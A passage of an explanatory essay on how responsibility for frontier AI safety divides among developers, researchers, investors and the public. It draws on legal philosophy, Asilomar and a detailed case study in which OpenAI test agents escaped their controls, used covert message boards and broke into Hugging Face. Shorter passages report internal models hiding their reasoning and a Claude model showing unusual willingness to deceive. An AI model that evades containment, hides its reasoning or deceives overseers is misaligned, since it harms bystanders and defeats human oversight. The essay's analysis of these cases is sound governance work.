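# Who is responsible for making advanced AI safe: developers, investors or the public?

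## What does it mean to be responsible for making AI safe?

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known in the field as frontier AI. Others fund that work, use the results, or live with the consequences without having had a say. Several parties could take on the job of making these systems safe, and several could be held accountable for the damage when that job is done badly. Engineers, companies, investors, lawmakers and philosophers of law disagree about how to divide these two duties.

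Investors fund a developer, the company that trains a model. The developer employs researchers, who design the training, run the tests and look for ways to make models behave as intended (universities employ others who do similar work). The model then goes to a deployer, a firm or public body that builds it into a product or service. A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications is a deployer, and the clerk who works with the model is a user. An applicant whom the bank turns down because of the model's score is a person affected, and may never learn that a model was involved. Regulators are outside this chain but can set conditions at any point along it if the law lets them.

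Making AI safe means preventing several kinds of harm. A model can fail by accident, as when it gives a nurse the wrong dose for a patient. People can misuse a model that works well, for instance to write malicious software. A model can also escape human control while pursuing an aim nobody gave it; researchers call such a model misaligned. The kind of harm affects who is responsible. Misuse involves a wrongdoer outside the company, and a wrong dose involves the hospital, while responsibility for loss of control usually falls on the developer.

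### The senses of the word

H.L.A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, told a story in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, though he insisted that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning he was sane. The courts held him responsible in a criminal case for negligence and in a civil case for the lives and property lost. As Karin Boxer explains in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, Hart sorted these uses into four kinds: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, capacity-responsibility and liability-responsibility.

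Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind because it doesn't imply blame. A burst pipe can be responsible for a flooded kitchen, and Boxer points out that storms, animals and omissions can be responsible in the same way.

Role-responsibility comes with a job, even an informal one. In Hart's example, two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. The friend with the maps has that duty from the moment they agree, whether or not anyone gets lost. Role-responsibility is therefore forward-looking, a duty to see to it that something goes well. In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, Van de Poel distinguishes this kind of responsibility from three backward-looking kinds: accountability, blameworthiness and liability.

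Hart used "capacity" to mean the ability to understand reasons and act on them. An adult who pulls a tablecloth off a laid table has this ability, and a toddler who does the same lacks it. People who say that only engineers are able to make AI safe are talking about a different ability, the power to reduce a particular risk, and it is easy to confuse the two.

Hart's list leaves out being answerable. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks this omission misplaced the emphasis by making responsibility look like a preliminary to blame. If a stranger knocks you over in the street, you begin by asking why he did it. He may offer a justification (he was pulling you out of the way of a bus) or an excuse (he panicked, and anyone would have). If he replies that somebody pushed him, he has given you a cause and is no longer presenting himself as someone who acted for reasons.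 Accountability also requires a listener who can impose consequences. A driver who explains a collision to a passer-by is only answering for it, but she is accountable when she explains it to a police officer.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or accept another sanction. A lease may require a tenant to pay for a window that a guest breaks, even if the tenant was out at the time.

Because "responsible" has several senses, "who is responsible?" can have several correct answers at once. Gardner complains that writers on the subject often confused these senses when arguing with one another, and sometimes in their own thinking. In *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, Vincent (2010) distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and uses them to locate common sources of dispute. Arguments about AI can be confused in the same way. The claim that only researchers can devise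 safe systems is about ability, while the claim that investors and the public are entitled to know the risks is about who must answer to whom. Someone could accept both claims, and much of the apparent conflict between them comes from treating each as a complete answer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A real case shows how much these senses of responsibility can differ. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets. (An agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out many steps on its own.) OpenAI had built the models the agents used, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it kept in-house. The attack happened during an internal test that OpenAI was running to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face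 Incident Technical Report* (2026), staff had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' true capabilities.

- **11 to 13 July.** The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and it did not yet know whose model was behind the attack.
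- **20 July.** OpenAI, which had noticed suspicious activity on its own systems the day before, concluded that its agents were probably the source and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.
- **26 August.** OpenAI published its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluators (bodies outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims), published their own analysis of the agents' behaviour on the same day.

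Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew it had caused the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

Causal responsibility is largely clear. OpenAI's models carried out the attack, as OpenAI acknowledged in its statement of 21 July. But they were not the only cause. The agents exploited a flaw in another firm's software, credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets, which Hugging Face has since closed. Calling those weaknesses a cause does not mean blaming Hugging Face for the break-in, just as a householder with a poor lock is not to blame for a burglary.

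The roles are also fairly clear. OpenAI was responsible for keeping the test contained, and Hugging Face for keeping its own service secure. But most of the usual chain is missing, since no deployer had bought the research model and no customer had typed anything into it. The harm went directly from a developer's laboratory to a bystander. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on someone who is not party to the activity and is not compensated.

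Hart's capacity sense raises the question of whether the agents could be responsible. They could be responsible as causes, as the winter storms were. Any stronger claim would need an argument that they act for reasons in Gardner's sense. Even if that argument succeeded, it would be of little practical use to Hugging Face, since a model has no money and no job to lose. OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it, as an owner might lock away dangerous equipment.

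The two companies answered for different things. Within days, Hugging Face told its users what had happened, advised them to change their access tokens and apologised for the disruption, although it had not started the trouble. OpenAI offered both of Gardner's forms of explanation, a justification and an excuse. Its justification is that evaluations like this one allow it to design safeguards before a model reaches the public, and that they measure little if the safeguards stay on. Its excuse is that the attack was an unintended by-product of models trying to solve their task. The statement that the models got around their controls is neither a justification nor an excuse, because it gives a cause without explaining why people at OpenAI acted as they did in the weeks before. Courts would have to decide under their own rules whether OpenAI must also pay, and having caused the harm would not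 be enough by itself to make it liable.

### Three tests for a duty to act

Most of those senses concern harm already done. For making AI safe, responsibility for preventing future harm matters more, and we need a way to decide who holds it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI experts, draws on risk governance research and uses three questions to assess any party's responsibility: whether it can reduce the risk, whether it ought to, and whether its failure to act would let the harm happen.

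Many people meet the ability test. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation or run it on systems with no access to outside networks. Hugging Face could have strengthened its defences, and its monitoring did catch the intrusion. The users whose credentials were publicly exposed could have revoked them. An investor cannot stop a test run but may have some influence over what a company spends on security. A regulator with the legal power could have set conditions for such tests in advance, but could hardly have stopped a run it did not know about.

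Being able to prevent a harm does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. Many outside security experts might have found the software flaw that the agents exploited, but none of them had a duty to look for it. OpenAI ought to have contained the test because it chose to run it with safeguards off, and because nobody else was in a position to agree to the risk. Hugging Face had a different kind of duty, owed to its users, to maintain ordinary security against any attacker. Reasonable people will disagree about how far responsibility extends beyond these two companies. Shareholders who profit from fast development owe something in fairness, but it is not obvious that they have a duty to supervise tests.

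The case becomes uncomfortable for OpenAI under the omission test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own report supports this in detail. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another, and also saw internet access that the rules disallowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to a security evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a piece of internal software. They took the software offline and tightened the controls. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before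 the attack began.

In OpenAI's defence, its staff did respond on 5 July, and the agents got out afterwards through a separate flaw that nobody had known about. Stopping the run on 27 June might therefore not have been enough. But OpenAI reports that the research agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had gone through training while the earlier board was in use, so leaving the matter alone may have done more harm than cutting one test short would have. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

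In this case all three tests point to the same company, but that will not always happen. Saeri and colleagues note that a party may be well able to deal with one risk, such as environmental harm, but have little capacity to deal with misalignment. If a criminal uses a released model to write malicious software, the criminal plainly ought to stop, but the developer may be the only party both able and willing to make the crime harder. A single answer for "AI safety" as a whole is unlikely to fit every kind of harm.

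### Many hands

OpenAI is itself made up of many people, so it faces what is usually called the problem of many hands, a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He thought that the two usual solutions, holding the person at the top fully responsible or spreading responsibility over the whole organisation, both distort the idea of responsibility.

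Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes problems with holding only the leader or only the organisation responsible. A leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for others responsible often stops there. If only the organisation is responsible, all its members are equally to blame or all are excused, whatever each of them did. In his view, people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. He adds that more people meet these conditions than one might expect if the outcome is described narrowly enough. Perhaps nobody caused "the environmental harm from an oil spill", but somebody may well have skipped the usual precautions when drilling. Ignorance is not always an excuse, since officials should expect the common kinds of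 mistake subordinates make, even though they need not foresee the exact one.

Responsibility for the events of that summer is also easier to assign when they are described more narrowly. No single person was responsible for the compromise of Hugging Face, but one person, or at most a small group, was responsible for the advice on 27 June to leave the run going. It is fair to ask whether ignorance excuses them, because knowledge within OpenAI was scattered. One team had seen the message board in May, and the responders who handled the June alert had linked it to an evaluation. Yet OpenAI says that even on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that the problem was a failure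 of alignment as much as of security, which suggests that at least two groups of specialists could each have thought it was the other's responsibility.

Sharing a duty can improve safety if each party has a task it must do regardless of what the others do. Two people who each check the back door at night protect a house better than one does, but if each assumes the other has checked, they protect it worse than one person would alone. Hugging Face's monitoring worked like a second check, because it did not depend on anything OpenAI knew or did, and it caught the intrusion when OpenAI's own controls had failed. OpenAI's report similarly calls for security controls that are robust and independent of one another. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, extended the point beyond security when he said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He has an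 interest in saying so, as his company's business is the open sharing of models, but the events of July support his claim.

Thompson admits that his remedy is ironic, since it adds more hands, each with a more precisely defined duty. After a failure, he argues, investigators should separate individuals' mistakes from the organisation's defects, then name particular people to oversee the organisation and correct it. If the overseers neglect this duty, everyone will know whom to blame next time. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individuals, which left reformers unable to tell which offices needed to change.

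OpenAI's report does better than that in one respect. It identifies the decisions by date and role, if not by name, and its plan includes a centralised process for responding to incidents. Thompson also wanted investigators to be independent, and the record on that is weaker. METR and Redwood Research did their analysis at OpenAI's request, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The alert of 27 June and the decision to let the run continue both came before that period.

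## Are researchers alone best placed to make AI safe?

Only OpenAI's staff could have acted on the alert of 27 June, because nobody outside the company knew about it. Outsiders learned of it two months later from a report by OpenAI. Some people conclude from gaps in knowledge like this one that the researchers who build AI systems should alone be in charge of making them safe.

The strongest version of that case has five premises:

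1. Safety is part of designing an AI system, as staying up is part of designing a bridge.
2. The people who design a system know it, and its faults, better than anyone else does.
3. Outsiders misjudge the risk, and their fear produces bad rules or stops good work.
4. Whoever can best solve a problem should have sole charge of it.
5. Researchers will use that charge well.

Few people defend all five together. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came close in May 2023, when he told NBC's *Meet the Press* that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible and nobody in government could get the rules right, but that the industry could get them roughly right. Even he expected government to add a regulatory structure later, and he was talking about companies, where researchers answer to executives.

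### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

The argument is older than AI, and its classic statement is *The Republic of Science* (1962) by Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi imagines a group of helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as they can. If each works alone on a share of the pieces, they will get almost nowhere, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. They do much better working in sight of one another, so that whenever someone places a piece, the rest can see what has become possible. Since nobody knows what the picture will be, they can only work a step at a time, and they do best when the most competent person takes each step. A director who told everyone where to look would reduce the group to the ability of one person.

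Polanyi thought science worked in the same way. Scientists choose their own problems, publish what they find and adjust to what others have published. None of them understands more than a small part of science, but each can judge work in fields close to their own, and these overlapping areas together cover the whole. Scientists therefore answer to one another and not to a higher authority. He considered attempts to steer research towards the public good "impossible and indeed nonsensical". He thought a society could stop a branch of science, as the Soviet Union had stopped genetics, but could not shape its development.

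Polanyi's favourite example was relativity. In January 1945 a BBC radio programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory might have, and neither could think of any. The atomic bomb followed within months. The story supports his point that nobody can plan discoveries by their uses. It also counts against making experts the sole judges of danger, because two very able people failed to foresee such a dangerous application.

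Polanyi's argument also depends on conditions that frontier AI doesn't meet. His scientists coordinate by reading one another's published results, but AI companies keep much of their work secret. His independent scientists have no superior, whereas a company can overrule or dismiss its researchers. He explicitly set aside the work of industrial and government laboratories. He was also explaining how to make science advance quickly, which is a different aim from making it safe. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, thinks Polanyi's main conclusions need moderating but takes seriously his warnings about economic influence on science. Those warnings apply with some force to AI companies.

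### Bridges that stay up

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, is usually credited with the remark that civil engineers have no separate phrase for bridges that don't fall down. His comparison with nuclear fusion is easier to trace. In a 2015 interview with the journal *Science*, he urged that students learn to think about human values as fusion researchers think about containment, according to Sophos News' *Artificial Intelligence expert likens AI dangers to nuclear weapons* (2015). Nobody regards containment as optional, because a fusion reactor that can't hold its fuel in place produces no useful power. Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at Google's DeepMind, has made the bridge comparison too. In his view, making AI robust is part of developing it, just as keeping a bridge standing is part of designing a bridge.

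Russell had already tried to turn this idea into a research programme. In January 2015 he drafted, and was the first to sign, an open letter that called on researchers to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more powerful. Thousands of people signed it. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for a share of the money that Elon Musk contributed, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) set out the agenda in detail. It included verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security against interference, and control (if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?).

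An engineer alone can in principle answer the question about verification. Whether this is the right system depends on what the people who will live with it want, so the agenda drew on law and economics as well as computer science. Russell has never treated safety as a matter for researchers only. Sharma (2025) quotes him explaining that he signed a later open letter, which called for a six-month pause in development, because he wanted regulation to have time to catch up. John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* concluded that AI is "too important to be left solely to the computer scientists" when describing a Berkeley course that Russell was planning with input from philosophers and economists.

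The premise is sound, but the bridge comparison does not support leaving designers alone. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), uses the comparison against his own field in *Why They're Worried* (2023), a set of interviews with people who signed the pause letter. A civil engineer with a new idea for a bridge, he says, won't "just build a bridge and let the public try it". Bridge builders work under codes that others wrote, and other people inspect their work.

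The collapse of the Quebec Bridge shows why researchers alone are not best placed to make AI safe. In 1907 the half-built bridge fell into the St Lawrence River and killed 75 workers. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, was among the most respected bridge designers in North America. When the Canadian government proposed that another engineer review his specifications, he objected, and the government gave way. The design had underestimated the bridge's own weight. The royal commission attributed the collapse to errors of judgement by Cooper and the engineer who had drawn up the design. Safety had clearly been part of Cooper's job, but nobody had the standing to correct him when he was wrong.

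AI safety also includes work beyond design. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which draws on failures in real systems, safety problems are often most pronounced in specification, integration and maintenance, stages that theoretical work on AI safety tends to neglect. If a hospital connects a well-designed model to the wrong patient database, the model's designers may never hear about the problem. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to defining the field as a branch of safety engineering, because this excludes projects that would count under a broader definition based on preventing harm. A plausible example is a law that makes companies report accidents.

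### What designers know and what others have found

A developer's researchers have training data, internal logs and models that nobody else has seen. In late November 2026, Business Standard, citing Axios, reported that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worried that their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Some of these models were reportedly far more capable than any on sale. An outsider could not have raised that worry with any authority, which is about the best evidence there is for the second premise.

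But researchers can know a system better than anyone else and still not know it well. Bridge designers understand steel, whereas the people who train a large language model specify only the learning process that produces it. When CNN (2023) asked Russell whether we know anything about how such models work, he replied, "To a first approximation? No," though he said he could explain how to make one. Researchers have since learned to trace some of what happens inside a model, so his answer is now too strong. They still rely heavily on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, however, and Business Standard also reported that some internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations.

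Independent evaluators have repeatedly found problems that developers had missed. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a United States government body, had found two previously unknown security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that British and American government testers had found ways around its safeguards, including one that led it to restructure them because a patch would not have been enough. Earlier that year Apollo Research, a British evaluator, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found it unusually willing to deceive, and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic changed the model's training before release and said this had largely fixed the problem.

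In each of these cases the developer invited the testers in and often gave them access that the public lacks. Outsiders without that access would have found less, so the evidence supports combining developers' knowledge with that of outside evaluators. Evaluators bring different skills and have no attachment to the design. A government security team, for example, has seen attacks that a software company may not have seen.

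Hugging Face recognised the July 2026 attack on its systems before OpenAI did, although it knew nothing about the agents involved, because it knew what normal activity looked like on those systems. That knowledge has little to do with technical skill. A developer may know its model better than anyone and still know less than a hospital, a bank or a hosting company about what the model is doing on that organisation's systems.

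### Whose fear is it?

Laypeople and experts disagree about risk, sometimes by a wide margin. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported how different groups ranked the risks of thirty activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of college students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, well above either lay group's ranking. People who think outsiders fear the wrong things can cite these rankings as support.

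Slovic explains that the experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths they expected in a year. The lay groups could often estimate those deaths fairly well, but they also gave weight to whether a danger was catastrophic, whether people had chosen to face it, and whether it threatened later generations. This is a different view of what makes a risk bad, so experts can't correct it as they would an arithmetic mistake.

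Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops is probably the best evidence that public fear can stop good work. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research from more than 130 projects and concluded that genetically modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. European farmers nevertheless had almost no genetically modified crops to grow except one insect-resistant maize. In 2015 the European Union let member states ban such crops on grounds other than safety, and more than half did. Defenders of the bans fairly point out that people also objected to corporate control of seed, but many of the fears were about health, and the research did not support them.

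A dispute over the same technique in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended very differently. Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for work on it, which alarmed the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci. The city council obtained a halt to the riskier experiments and set up a review board of local residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse and a heating-oil dealer. After months of hearing scientists argue on both sides, the board recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council passed this into law in 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. People there were just as afraid, but they were given time, evidence and a definite question to answer.

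In AI, much of the alarm comes from insiders. Barto and the roboticist Alan Winfield both signed the pause letter, and Winfield told the same interviewers that the industry releases products it doesn't understand for the sake of profit. The employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are insiders too. Other experts are dismissive. In 2015 Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, called runaway AI bad science fiction, while Russell compared people who doubted it would arrive to a driver heading for a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol. Outsiders who want to trust the experts therefore have to decide which ones to believe.

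### Knowing best and being in charge

Even if everyone agreed on who the experts were, it would not follow that they should be in charge. The political philosopher David Estlund called this mistake the expert/boss fallacy in the online journal Cato Unbound (2006). Replying to the economist Bryan Caplan, he imagined someone arguing that economists should have more votes because they know best about economic policy. He objected, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The argument lacks a principle that connects knowledge with authority.

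Estlund (2007) uses medicine in *Democratic Authority* to argue that expertise alone does not give someone authority over others. It would be stupid to hold a vote on how to treat a patient, and sensible people defer to the doctor. But the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from medical skill. A brilliant surgeon who operated on someone who had refused would be committing an assault, even if the operation succeeded. Most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so political authority needs another basis. Estlund objects to basing it on expertise because people can reasonably doubt who the experts are. He argues that if those who know the truth should rule, you must accept rule by whoever holds the true religion, even if you sincerely believe they are mistaken.

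He doesn't conclude that all opinions count equally, or that nobody may give orders. Objections from people who simply want to dominate others carry no weight. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) he says his question isn't rhetorical and sometimes has a good answer. Similarly, a jury's verdict binds people partly because trials tend to get things right, and it binds them even when the jury is wrong, whereas a private citizen who happens to know the truth gains no right to punish anyone.

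A defender of the researchers could reply that they don't rule anybody, because they make a product that nobody has to use. The reply is serious, since Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid by command, and releasing a model is not a command. It works fairly well for a customer who has read the warnings, but not for Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The word "sole" in the fourth premise also implies something close to authority, because it means that when researchers decide to go ahead, nobody else may forbid it. Researchers would need to justify that to other people, and their skill at the work doesn't justify it.

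Some philosophers also oppose rule by experts on the grounds that no sufficiently reliable expertise exists on many political questions. This objection fits AI fairly well, because nobody has a track record of containing systems more capable than their makers.

### How much evidence is enough?

Deciding that a system is safe takes judgment as well as technical knowledge, even in bridge engineering, so the fourth premise can't be defended by treating safety as a purely technical finding that only researchers can make. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), a technical paper on designing safer agents, considers a designer who builds in a safety factor of three and asks how the designer knows that three is enough. The steel manufacturer can supply good figures for the strength of the beams. Past records are a weaker guide to the worst wind the bridge will ever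 meet, and the risk of oscillation is hard to estimate by any method, so at some point the designer has to stop calculating and decide whether the margin is enough.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We ask for much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic test, that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or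 rejecting a true one.

The following example is invented, but it shows where the disagreement lies. Two teams in a company study the same model and agree that releasing it carries a 1% chance of disaster. They count the benefit of a successful release as 1 unit. Team A thinks the disaster would be 50 times as bad as the success would be good, and Team B thinks 500 times. Both also agree that six more months of safety work would halve the risk, at the cost of a tenth of the benefit. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives these expected values:

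| | Release now | Wait six months | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (disaster 50 times as bad) | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Team B (disaster 500 times as bad) | −4.01 | −1.60 | 0 |

Team A wants to release the model after a delay, while Team B doesn't want to release it at all. Further testing won't settle this, because the teams agree about the model but disagree about how bad the disaster would be compared with the good the model would do. Researchers have no special skill at weighing that for everyone else.

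The figures also depend on whose benefit the teams count. Suppose every estimate of the danger stays the same, but a rival will take half of the company's benefit while the company waits. Waiting is then worth only about 0.20 to Team A, so it releases at once. But the public may lose very little if the rival sells a similar product, so waiting could still be better for the public.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and leave the decision to others. This is an attractive division of labour for AI, because researchers could report a risk of, say, 1% and someone accountable to the public could decide whether that is low enough. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability is accepting the hypothesis that the figure is right, and so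 must still decide whether the evidence for it is good enough.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) showed that researchers can make value judgements when they classify data, before anyone calculates a probability. One of her cases was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver over a dozen years and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, so the pathologists had to judge how to classify them. Counting every doubtful case as a tumour risks rules that are stricter than necessary, while counting none of them risks people's health.

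The same thing happens when researchers test an AI model. A tester reads a record in which the model gives a false account of what it has just done, and must classify the episode as deception or an ordinary mistake. Enough of these decisions could change an estimate from 1% to 3%, or the reverse. OpenAI's on-call staff made such a decision on 27 June when they advised that the run did not need to stop. They had to weigh the disruption of interrupting an evaluation for a false alarm against the harm of ignoring a real one, and that harm fell largely on another company.

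Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful because a published estimate is far easier to challenge than a bare assurance. But it works only if outsiders can see how the researchers classified the doubtful cases, or can have someone else reclassify them.

### Asilomar

People who trust researchers to regulate themselves usually cite the 1970s, when biologists set limits on their own work. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They feared, for example, that common gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

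They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. They deferred a few kinds of experiment, including those with genes from highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funds most American biomedical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines that bound the scientists it funded. Private companies could choose whether to follow them.

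The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Journalists attended, as did a few lawyers, whose talk on the last evening about who might have to pay for an accident is said to have focused the scientists' attention. Environmental groups, laboratory technicians and people who lived near the laboratories had no real part in the meeting. Science for the People, an organisation of radical scientists, wrote to the conference to protest that biologists could not wisely regulate themselves alone. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared the meeting to arsonists forming their own fire brigade. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work, but complained that they alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, and so had made public policy in private.

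Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that the scientists at Asilomar had reduced a broad question about the future to a narrow one about containment, which only they were qualified to answer. By contrast, James Watson, who shared the Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, came to complain that the danger had been imaginary and the restrictions a waste of time.

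Berg defended the meeting in *Nature* in 2008, arguing that scientists had stopped before any harm occurred, that the precautions had let them learn as they went, and that the openness had won public trust. The record supports him to a considerable extent. The institutes relaxed the guidelines over the following years as evidence accumulated, and no epidemic came out of a recombinant DNA laboratory. But we would expect the same if Watson was right, so the good outcome can't show how well the precautions worked.

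Paul Berg, who helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, doubted that the same approach would work again. He wrote that most of the scientists in 1975 worked for public institutions and could say what they thought, whereas by 2008 many worked for companies with commercial interests. His description of 2008 fits frontier AI better than it fits biology. The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments also lasted because the field was small and most of its members depended on one funder. In 2017 AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar and agreed on 23 principles. One urged teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but no body had the power to enforce the principles.

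In February 2025 about 300 people met at the conference centre for an anniversary meeting, *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology*. This time the organisers put biological weapons and the use of AI in biology on the agenda, and invited social scientists, ethicists and students as well as biologists. Participants discussed mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that our immune systems might not recognise. At the end they published a series of non-binding appeals, which they called entreaties. A wider range of people took part than in 1975, but they had less power to make decisions.

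### What researchers can claim

Asilomar shows that researchers can notice a danger early, stop work voluntarily and devise good precautions. It gives much less support to the fifth premise, that researchers will act well when they alone are in charge, because they were not in sole charge for long. Within sixteen months a public agency had taken over the guidelines, and within two years a city had added its own.

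Researchers who know a system should design its safeguards and make the first estimate of its dangers, and nobody else can do this without them. Other people should also check that estimate, and researchers have no special right to decide how much danger others must accept. In the July case, OpenAI's engineers were the right people to build the closed test environment, but not to decide alone that the run could continue once the environment had started to leak.

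## What can a researcher do who thinks an employer's system is unsafe?

Researchers may be the only people with evidence that a model is dangerous and still have no say over what happens to it. The company owns the model, and its executives decide whether to keep training it, release it or shut it down. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, an employer can also fire a researcher for any reason not prohibited by law or contract.

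Pay gives researchers another reason to keep quiet. AI companies pay them largely in equity, a stake in the company that usually vests (becomes theirs to keep) over several years, so someone who resigns early loses whatever hasn't vested. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that departing OpenAI staff also had to sign a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, thought he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

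Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have existed. He said he had not known about it, but Piper then published company papers, signed by him, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former staff from the promise. But a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out, and nobody can count the warnings that people decided not to give.

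### Objecting and refusing

A researcher risks least by objecting inside the company, and that is enough if the person who hears the objection is able and willing to act. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning because the cold might stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters. The people they told could have stopped the launch, but NASA officials pushed back and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

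Researchers who object can also put their jobs at risk, though outsiders often can't tell whether an objection led to a dismissal. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the company had held against him a memo he had sent to board members about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure and gave a leak as the reason. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a harmless planning document he had shared with outside researchers.

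Refusing to do the work has succeeded more often than one might expect, at least when the people refusing are hard to replace. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that a group of senior Google engineers had declined to build a security feature the company needed to win sensitive military contracts, and that Google had postponed it. In the same year thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons work. It dropped that promise in 2025, when many of the protesters had presumably left the company.

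California law protects an employee who refuses a task that would break the law. A researcher who refuses to help train a model that is legal but seems dangerous has no such protection and could be fired.

### Signing a letter

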